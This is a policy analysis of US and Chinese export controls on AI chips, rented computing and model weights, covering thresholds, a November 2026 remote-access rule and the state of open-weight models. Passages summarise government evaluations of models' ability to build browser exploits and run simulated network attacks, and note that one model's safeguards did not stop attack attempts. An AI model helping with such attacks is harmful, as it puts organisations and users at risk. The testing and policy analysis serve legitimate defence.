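GAO criticized the government's reasons for raising the thresholds. In 1998 it found that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers reported losing no sales there to those suppliers. Foreign competition was therefore a weak reason for the 1996 increase. In 2002 the government justified raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS mainly on the grounds that such computers were widely available, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found the analysis inadequate. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006)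 found that the next justification also fell short of what a 1998 law required.

GAO did not think keeping the limits low would have worked either. In December 2000 it called the whole system ineffective because the controls applied to individual machines. Buyers had linked uncontrolled computers, made from ordinary parts, into clusters that reached 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. Officials can raise a threshold as products improve, but no threshold for a single machine can stop someone from buying many machines and linking them.

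MTOPS was also a crude measure because it gave a computer's theoretical peak speed, not its speed on a particular problem. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the computer industry and others argued by 2003 that it no longer reflected how computers were built, but nobody agreed on a replacement. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with weighted teraflops. The new formula counted high-precision arithmetic and gave more weight to the processors used in scientific simulation, which are designed to handle long lists of numbers. The same rule moved Bulgaria from Tier 3 to Tier 1.

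### Chips just below the line

In October 2022, BIS applied a similar approach to AI chips. ECCN 3A090 covers the chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. At first, 3A090 covered only chips that had a processing performance of at least 4,800, by the measure BIS now calls TPP, and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a link speed of 400. It made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, and called it the H800. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit. The H800 had the same TPP, but its slower links made it legal to export to China.

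The link-speed condition was meant to stop buyers from combining chips into large clusters. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024 by writing software to work around the slower links.

BIS dropped link speed as a criterion in October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). In its place it added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets two levels of control:

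- Entry 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- Entry 3A090.b covers weaker data-center chips. They have a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The density threshold keeps a chipmaker from avoiding the 4,800 TPP limit by cutting a large chip into smaller ones. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters and a density of about 19. If Nvidia cut it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit, but the density would still be about 19 and all four would need a license.

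BIS also created what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a gray zone, in which exporters of chips just below the main limit had to notify the government before shipping. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fall below both levels. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent under the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is under the 3.2 threshold. It also has more memory bandwidth than the H100. Bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads from its memory, and it often limits how fast a finished model can answer questions. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for running models. The government and Nvidia later argued for months over its sale to China.

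TPP doesn't measure memory. In January 2026 BIS added a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second, alongside a TPP limit of 21,000, for chips that officials could consider case by case for export to China, according to the Federal Register (2026). Applicants also had to list the customers who would use the chips remotely.

Ordinary products have already caught up with the 2022 limit, as they did with MTOPS. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card Nvidia released in October 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300. BIS had to write a lighter procedure for chips not meant for data centers, and Nvidia made a slightly slower card for Chinese gamers.

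### Country groups and caps in 2025

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule limited both which chips a country could buy and how much computing power. It divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 favored places could buy advanced chips under a license exception. Officials would deny license applications for Macau and Country Group D:5 by default. Most other countries, including Poland, India, Israel and the Gulf states, could buy computing power only up to a cap.

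A buyer in a capped country could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and these small orders did not count toward the cap. Officials would presume approval of larger orders until the country had imported 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 through 2027. A government could roughly double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two programs that let large, approved data-center companies avoid the caps. One let a company from a capped country install the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s over two years. The other let companies from favored countries build almost anywhere, provided they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in favored countries and no more than 7 percent in any one other country.

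An American cloud company with a million H100s could put up to 250,000 of them outside the favored countries, but at most 70,000 in any one non-favored country, so it would need at least four such countries to use its full allowance.

The caps were loose compared with what a training run needs. Fifty thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. The rule would not have stopped a capped country from training a frontier model of that time if the country had put most of its chips in one place. It would still have kept most of the world's large clusters in the United States and among its allies. Buyers could also have split their orders to use the small-order exception. Thirty companies that each bought just under 26.9 million TPP would together have imported as much as the national cap. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody found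 out how much of this would have happened.

### The November 2026 rule on rented access

The 2025 rule and earlier chip controls let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centers abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, blocks much of that access. According to its announcement, BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation.

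Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, anyone who ships advanced chips to a data center outside the United States, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know the data center gives or will give companies from Macau or the D:5 countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of all the chips' ratings. As with sales of chips, a company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Officials review applications case by case, and no license exception applies.

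Suppose a data center in Johor, Malaysia, has 10,000 H200 chips, which have the same TPP as H100s, and rents 500 to one Chinese company and 300 to another. WilmerHale reads the rule as counting all the access that covered companies receive, so the total is 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP, and the operator's suppliers need a license. If the second company rented only 200, the total would be 11.1 million TPP and the suppliers would not need one.

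**Linked data centers.** The threshold applies to linked sites as a group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if the connection is only digital. This answers the objection GAO raised in 2000, because a buyer can no longer stay under the limit by spreading machines around a cluster.

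A chip seller has to obtain its data center customer's records of screening renters, including whether anyone from a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or can't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation until the seller resolves the doubt, according to the National Law Review.

The rule also covers some customers who aren't Chinese. According to Holland & Knight, BIS considers a data center to be serving a Chinese company if it rents to a Singaporean company that trains models for the Chinese company or supplies it with models. Read literally, this might cover a developer that runs its model on a large cluster in Malaysia and sells access to a bank in Shanghai. The 2025 rule did not restrict that kind of access.

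An operator that bought chips lawfully needs a license if it later takes on enough Chinese customers to cross the threshold, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". American-owned data centers abroad are not exempt.

The one exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app. The renter must use the chips for nothing else, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Software that generates new content does not qualify. Officials will find it difficult to check how the chips are used, because a cluster can rank videos in the daytime and train a language model at night.

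### New destinations

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Officials consider national security, the country's own export controls and how well it cooperates with BIS. Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report. According to the National Law Review (2026), the report must give the parties, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licenses again, except for transactions among approved companies. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and BIS has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

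Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks smugglers will move to other countries. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, he suggests Bhutan or Nepal could be the next hubs and says the US government should at least see every purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world. The four Asian countries on the list had been the world's third, fourth, fifth and eighth largest importers of AI chips, according to McGuire, so the list at least starts where the problem was greatest.

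The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. McGuire calls this a huge loophole and predicts that Chinese companies will move their rented computing from Johor to northern Virginia. American providers would be easier to watch than Malaysian ones, and a court could order them to hand over records. But the rule gives them no reason to turn away Chinese customers, who could train equally useful models in Virginia.

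### Can an export law reach a computing service?

ECRA gives Commerce power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. A data center that rents out computing time does not send its customer a chip, a program or a blueprint. For that reason, BIS concluded in a 2009 opinion that its regulations did not cover such services, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

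The government's position is strongest before chips are shipped. Export rules have long restricted items based on what the buyer will do with them, as the catch-all controls on missile parts do. The government would be applying the same principle if it blocked a chip shipment to a data center that will serve the Chinese military's suppliers. It can also argue that changing an item's end use within a foreign country counts as a transfer under the EAR, even if the item stays where it is.

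The case is weaker for a data center that has had its chips for two years and signs up a new tenant. The operator still uses the chips to rent out computing time, so only the customer seems to have changed. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition that existing operators would violate if they continued without a license after 90 days. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which the House passed in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). A challenger would ask why BIS needed that bill if it could already regulate remote access, as it has now done.

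A court might still side with BIS, because a challenger would have to show that the rule violates a clear statutory prohibition, and ECRA does not clearly forbid it. Most operators will also want to keep buying American chips, so the threat of losing their supply may be enough to make them comply, regardless of how a court rules.

BIS also said that some rentals were already illegal. Since October 2023 its regulations have required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in a D:5 country. BIS now reads that phrase to include a remote customer that uses more than half of a data center's computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. If an operator with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, the rental totals 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold of 12 million, but the operator's supplier may have violated the older rule.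 If an operator with 100,000 H100s rents 40,000 to Chinese companies, the supplier would not have violated the older rule, but the rentals would far exceed the new threshold.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. BIS had told companies otherwise in its own opinions for years, and punishing them for relying on those opinions would look unfair. BIS could also use the reinterpretation to pursue data centers that mainly served Chinese companies before November 2026, which it can't do under the new section.

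### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so up to 757 of them stay below 12 million. The limit for the newer B300 is 222 chips, or about three racks.

At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at full speed, but clusters often run well below that. At 40 percent of full speed, or 3 × 10^17 operations per second, 10^26 operations would take about ten and a half years. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the time, because chips perform those operations twice as fast. Even reaching the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations would take about a year at 16-bit precision.

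BIS could have set the threshold much higher if its only aim were to stop Chinese companies from training models of 10^26 operations abroad. Finishing such a run in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, nearly forty times the limit. The low limit also restricts running models, which the BIS text mentions alongside training, since serving a finished model to millions of people takes thousands of chips. It makes splitting a training run impractical too, because a developer would have to find 39 data centers that each stayed just under the limit and then get them to work on one model, at which point they would count as linked.

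The threshold still allows useful work. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The same run would take about five months on 757 H100s, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent enough chips to train a model as good as the best open one of late 2024. It can no longer rent enough to keep up with the current frontier or to sell a popular model at scale. Because the rule limits only scale, a Chinese manufacturer can still rent a few dozen chips for its design software.

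### Training across several sites

The linked-site provision matters because developers already train across sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest version of its first Gemini model in several data centers at once. Those sites belonged to one company and were linked by very fast connections.

Ordinary connections can be enough if sites exchange updates less often. In standard training, all the chips exchange updates after every step. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, also published in 2023, lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results, which cut communication by up to 500 times in small experiments. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each and steps that last ten seconds, exchanging all the weights at every step would need 200 gigabytes per second. Exchanging them once every 500 steps would need 0.4 gigabytes per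 second, a capacity that a company can lease from a telephone carrier.

In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers across three continents. By the formula in the previous BIS rule (six operations per weight for each piece of text), the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, or about 1/1,700 of 10^26. The method worked at that small scale, but results usually get somewhat worse as more sites join. A large run would also need many thousands of chips at every site, which an operator would notice.

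The harder problem is a customer that links the data centers itself. If a Chinese company rents 700 chips from each of five unrelated landlords and connects them with its own software, the landlords may not know about each other. The sites are arguably linked data centers, and the chip seller has to check for such links, but it could learn of them only from the customer. The combined 3,500 chips would still be far too few to train a frontier model. Answering users' questions doesn't require linking the sites, so the company could add more of them for that purpose.

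### Rented and smuggled chips

Estimates of how much computing power China rents vary widely, even within one publication. ChinaTalk put the share at two-fifths of China's AI computing power in the introduction to McGuire's interview, published on about the same date as the rule. Shortly afterwards, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put the share at about a fifth overall, or a third of the power in clusters suited to training the most advanced models. That third would equal about 1.2 million H100s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the share could reach about a third by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

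The rented capacity is easy to find. ChinaTalk, using data from the research group Epoch AI, reports that about 94 percent of the tracked foreign computing power at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centers in Johor, few enough for a regulator with a small number of inspectors to watch. One data-center company there gets 69 percent of its revenue from a single customer with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The recommender exemption could therefore matter a lot. If ByteDance says its chips only rank videos, BIS will have to decide how to check.

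ChinaTalk's model suggests that each additional tenth of the rented supply that the rule stops would delay China's growth in frontier computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, the six-month delay in its title would require stopping more than half of that supply. The model leaves out how well Chinese developers use the computing power they have, and its largest uncertainty is how much of the rented supply the rule will reach. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of his company's next models. Lau had little reason to alarm shareholders, so his statement is fairly good evidence that the rule is constraining Chinese developers.

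Smuggling is the other route, and the figures for it are less certain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of servers and cooling, that would be around a million H100s, about as many as ChinaTalk estimates for rented frontier clusters. Nanos, Patel and Sherman work for SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on the chip industry, and outsiders can't check its count.

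Criminal cases give smaller but firmer numbers. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports an alleged scheme to move $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers from Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer, to China through intermediaries. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a data-center company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Buying them was not in itself an offense, and an investigation doesn't show that the company sent any to China. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found indirect evidence that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The laboratories could only have rented those chips or smuggled them.

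Closing a rental route makes both smuggling and renting in the United States more attractive. Smuggling leaves more traces than copying a file, because someone has to buy, ship and house the servers and supply them with several megawatts of power. But the traces help only if officials follow them up, and according to McGuire the Trump administration had not been enforcing existing rules against smuggling before November.

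### Scoring computing power

The five conditions for a workable tier give different results for a chip, a cluster and rented access.

| Condition | Chip | Cluster in one buyer's hands | Rented access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can measure it before the transfer | Yes, from published specifications | Yes, if sellers report every sale | Partly; the seller depends on the data center's answers |
| It tracks the danger | Loosely; TPP leaves out memory and links | Better, because training needs scale | Best for scale, but it says little about the purpose |
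| Buyers can't easily split or disguise it | No; they buy more small chips | Partly; they can use several companies | Partly; the linked-site rule helps with training but not with running models |
| The dangerous value changes slowly | No | No | No |
| Few suppliers operate outside the scheme | Mostly, for the best chips | Mostly | Yes for American chips abroad, but the rule exempts data centers in the United States |

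Computing power meets the conditions about measurement and suppliers better than model weights do, because chips are physical and few companies can make them. It does worst on the condition about change. Chips improve every year, so a fixed limit of 12 million TPP allows fewer of them over time and will eventually catch ordinary customers. If BIS keeps that limit, a Chinese retailer's modest cluster in Singapore may need a license in a few years. If BIS raises it to match new hardware, companies will be able to rent more operations each year, and more efficient training will let them achieve more with each one.

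Clinton and Bush repeatedly raised the MTOPS limits, and GAO found more than once that officials had not properly justified the new figure. BIS could instead publish each year how much computing power a frontier training run needs and how many people a cluster of a given size can serve, and set the limit as a fraction of those figures. Exporters would then know in advance how the limit would move. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster has urged industry to write about the threshold and how sites are added together.

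## Whether other suppliers defeat a tier: open weights, China and allies

Export officials have long asked whether a buyer they refuse can get the same thing elsewhere. The EAR's term for this is foreign availability, which exists when buyers in a country can in fact obtain an item of comparable quality from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. Administrations have used the idea selectively. Clinton's officials cited foreign competition that GAO could not find as one reason for raising the computer limits, yet his 1996 encryption order excused Commerce from considering foreign products.

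Most of the definition is easy to apply to AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, comes from a Chinese developer, Moonshot, and anyone can download it and make as many copies as they want. It is harder to judge whether a model's quality is comparable, and the answer changes every few weeks.

Much of the case for a one-country tier depends on that answer. Such a tier would be a class of American models that Washington withholds from foreigners without other governments joining in. The case has four premises:

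1. American developers are ahead.
2. Their lead matters for security.
3. Withholding the models preserves the lead.
4. The cost is bearable.

### How large the lead is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka found the first date on which a publicly sold closed model had scored as high on the same index. On December 3 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a company that uses open models but avoids Chinese ones is about three months further behind.

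*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot see in advance. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can train for public tests.

Export officials care most about hacking, and government testers have directly measured how far open models trail the frontier at it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models it tested in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind. Its figure for models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so it probably understated their abilities slightly.

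In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They scored how far the model got toward a working attack on each flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. The best earlier open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

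The testers also ran the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organizations.

These figures understate how useful Kimi K3 is to an ordinary criminal, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards and a criminal would face them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal may get more help from Kimi K3 even though it is the weaker model.

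Since July the gap in hacking has narrowed sharply. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on the same set of browser flaws, against 83 for Claude Fable 5.1, 91 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra, according to a table in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家). Moonshot had already removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The July and October scores come from different testers, so the size of the jump is approximate. On ExploitGym, another exploit benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 20.7, about half of GPT-6 Astra's 42.4.

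American developers do lead, then, but by somewhere between three and ten months, depending on the test.

### What a few months are worth

An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the target. In October, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack. GLM 5.3 could do this even though it was six or seven months behind the best closed models at the time.

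The best reply is that a lead gives defenders time. AISI calls the gap a "preparation time", in which organizations with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix their weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. With a gap of only four to seven months, a bank that needs three months to find and fix its flaws would finish with one to four months to spare, but a hospital that updates its systems once a year would not finish in time.

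This reply supports withholding models from likely attackers, but not barring all foreigners from them, as the June 2026 order did, because allied defenders need the model to make use of the preparation time.

### Whether denial preserves the lead

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that denying China access has so far shrunk the US lead, which narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls. Chinese open models went from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. They think the controls may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away.

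The traffic figures are weak evidence for this, because customers also choose models for their price. The narrowing gap is better evidence, but nobody can observe how fast it would have narrowed without the controls. More recent reports support denial. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could widen to about nine months, from three to six, because Chinese developers are losing rented chips and American companies are guarding their models' outputs more closely. It cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases for lack of chips.

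Both sides mostly argue about inputs. Withholding chips slows a rival down because chips help it train its own model. Withholding a finished model from customers slows a rival developer only if using the model would have helped it catch up, and the main way it could help is distillation.

### Distillation

A developer can distill a stronger model without receiving its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. The answers serve as finished examples, so the developer does not have to find the same things through expensive trial and error.

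The amounts of text are small. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) each would total 20 billion tokens and cost a developer $500,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. That is a thousandth of a 20-trillion-token training run. The 2025 rule on weights counted a teacher model's operations only when its output made up more than a tenth of the training, so it would not have counted them in this case.

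What a student model learns through distillation depends on which requests the teacher model answers. American companies filter requests for attack code, so a student should pick up general programming skill but little skill at writing attacks. Kimi K3's results in July fit this pattern, and The Decoder suggested then that distillation might explain the model's weakness at exploits. The evidence is indirect, and several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

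Developers can also catch up without distillation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the newer model's gains to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. A developer with enough chips can build skills this way that no teacher model would demonstrate.

A nationality rule is a poor defense against distillation, because a developer can buy access through an American account. Companies can respond more directly by limiting bulk use and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model. Anthropic strengthened its defenses in October without needing an export tier, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such measures, according to Tom's Hardware.

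### Publication

Publishing a model's weights gives others the whole model, whereas distillation passes on only part of its ability. AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model permanently loses the power to monitor for misuse, ban users or withdraw it. Governments can then act only on later models.

The government keeps some control over who can run the published model at scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes when compressed, far more than one ordinary graphics card can hold. A country without advanced chips would struggle to serve a model this large to millions of people.

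An attacker needs much less. AISI estimated that a full attempt at the simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open Chinese model, compared with about $85 with comparable Claude models. Chip controls will not stop anyone from spending these amounts.

### What denial costs among allies

Competitors began using the June order in their marketing almost at once. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The order changed the marketing more than the models, since training a model takes longer than a day, though Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. Singapore's national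 model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think also build on Qwen, which is a better sign of where governments turn when they want a model they control.

They add that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. That figure overstates the share that a ban on foreign nationals would shut out, because some have become citizens.

Allied governments learned in June that Washington can withdraw access within days. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, keep open-weight models in reserve, and pool resources with their neighbors. They do not think most countries can train their own frontier models, because the cost grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a program that costs $1 billion today would cost $8 billion to $43 billion in three years.

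Open weights are the main alternative to renting from American providers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of only 39 countries that host public cloud regions, 30 of which offer the chips that AI needs. It argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive users toward unaudited providers.

Europe has faced a similar choice before, over satellite navigation. In 1996 the United States promised to keep the civilian signal of its military-run GPS free to users worldwide, and in 2000 it stopped deliberately degrading that signal. The Pentagon also lobbied NATO allies against a European system, but the European Union approved one, Galileo, in 2002. Washington then negotiated with the EU, and in 2004 they agreed to make their civilian signals compatible. Galileo began service in 2016, after Europe had spent billions of euros on it.

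The United States never cut Europe off from GPS, but European governments built Galileo because it could do so and could go back on its assurances. Allies have a stronger reason to worry about AI, because the United States did cut them off in June 2026, though only for 18 days.

Europe would find it harder to do with AI what it did with Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. A navigation satellite works for more than a decade, while a model that matches today's best falls behind within months. An AI equivalent of Galileo would therefore more likely be a set of European data centers running other people's weights, and the best open weights are currently Chinese.

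Defenders of denial can reply that nothing of the kind has happened yet, and that customers wanting the best model still have to buy American. That is true for now, but Europe took 14 years to get from approval to service, so five months of calm is weak evidence. The harm from denial also depends heavily on how broad the tier is. Allies have lived for decades with American rules against supplying Iran or North Korea, but a tier that includes them gives them a reason to finance an alternative.

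### China's draft controls

China is considering its own controls on AI exports. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an official notice dated October 16, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licenses for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm JT&N. It was still a draft when JT&N wrote on November 17, but a registration requirement applied immediately. Companies must register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad, or before a company that owns them comes under foreign control, even if the deal is already under way.

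The draft requires a license to export the weights, unpublished source code and training methods of large models. A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- at least 10^26 training operations
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a place in the global top ten on public evaluations, for performance, use, safety or training efficiency, among other things

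No Chinese model had reached 10^26 training operations by October 20. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had at least 2 trillion weights.

Many Chinese models exceed the threshold for weights but not the one for training operations, because they use only a small part of their weights for each token (piece of text). Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but uses about 104 billion at a time. At six operations per weight used per token, it would need to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A model of the same size that used all its weights would need only 6 trillion. However, a developer can avoid the weight test by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights.

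The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Developers would need a license to publish a new model above the thresholds, but officials would grant it automatically. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps and websites, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The table compares the draft with the deleted American entry for weights.

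| | US entry 4E091 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 10^26 operations, rising as open models improved | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion weights or a top-ten place |
| Weights already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| Publishing a new model | No license | Automatic license |
| Use over the internet from abroad | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| Running the model in a foreign data center | Exception for companies from favored countries, with security conditions | License, which may be automatic if the developer owns the site |

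The similarity is partly deliberate, since the ministry said it had consulted international practice. If China adopts the draft, it will have an entry for model weights, while the United States, which wrote the first one, will have none.

### Could the two systems converge?

The US and Chinese governments could probably agree on which models to control. Both have used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and neither has restricted published weights or online access. They are unlikely to agree on whom to refuse, because each worries about the other. ChinaTalk reads much of the Chinese draft as protection for intellectual property. The draft's rule on foreign control would let Beijing block deals like Meta's purchase of the Chinese-founded startup Manus, which it has already forced the companies to undo.

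The United States and China share an interest in keeping attack tools from criminals and terrorists. China's commerce ministry gave misuse by "non-state actors" as a reason for its proposed controls, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry's draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require export licenses for AI that helps find software flaws. A common tier for models that pass an agreed hacking test would serve both countries without requiring either to trust the other with its best models. China's 1992 promise to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines without joining the regime is a precedent for parallel national rules.

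The main obstacle to a common tier against criminals is publication. The tier would be of little use if either country let developers publish the models in it, as China's automatic license does. Officials would still learn from the license which models were coming, and they could stop granting it automatically. So far Beijing has shown no wish to. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared, although the model is well over the limit of 2 trillion.

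### What an international listing would require

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the natural place to list model weights because it covers dual-use goods and software. Russia is a member and could block a listing. China, the second-largest supplier, is not a member, so the list would not apply there unless China chose to follow it.

Members would also need a boundary that every government could apply in the same way. A compute threshold currently covers American models but not Chinese ones, and most members have no testers of their own to run a hacking test. Joint work by UK AISI and CAISI shows that two governments can run the same tests and publish one result, which other members could adopt.

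Wassenaar's lists exclude software and technology "in the public domain", so a listing for model weights would cover a closed model that a company sends to one foreign partner but not an open model that everyone can download. If members made an exception to cover open models, each would have to require a license before publication, as the United States did for encryption source code in the 1990s, and would face the same free speech objections. A listing also would not cover remote use unless members changed their own laws on what counts as an export.

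The threshold would also have to change as models improve. China's commerce ministry promises to remove technologies from its catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Forty-odd governments that need consensus for every change would be slower than one ministry, and a delay of a few months could use up the whole lead the listing was meant to protect. They could avoid this by agreeing once on a rule for updating the threshold, such as setting it at the score of the best published model.

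Instead of using lists, Gomes would create a body that works somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with chips that can prove what they are running. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but AI inspectors could count only chips, not copies of a file, so such a body could verify more about data centers than about the spread of weights. Gomes acknowledges that most chips already in use cannot give that proof, which is a problem for his plan.

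## Chip sales to China: repeated executive changes and the response of Congress

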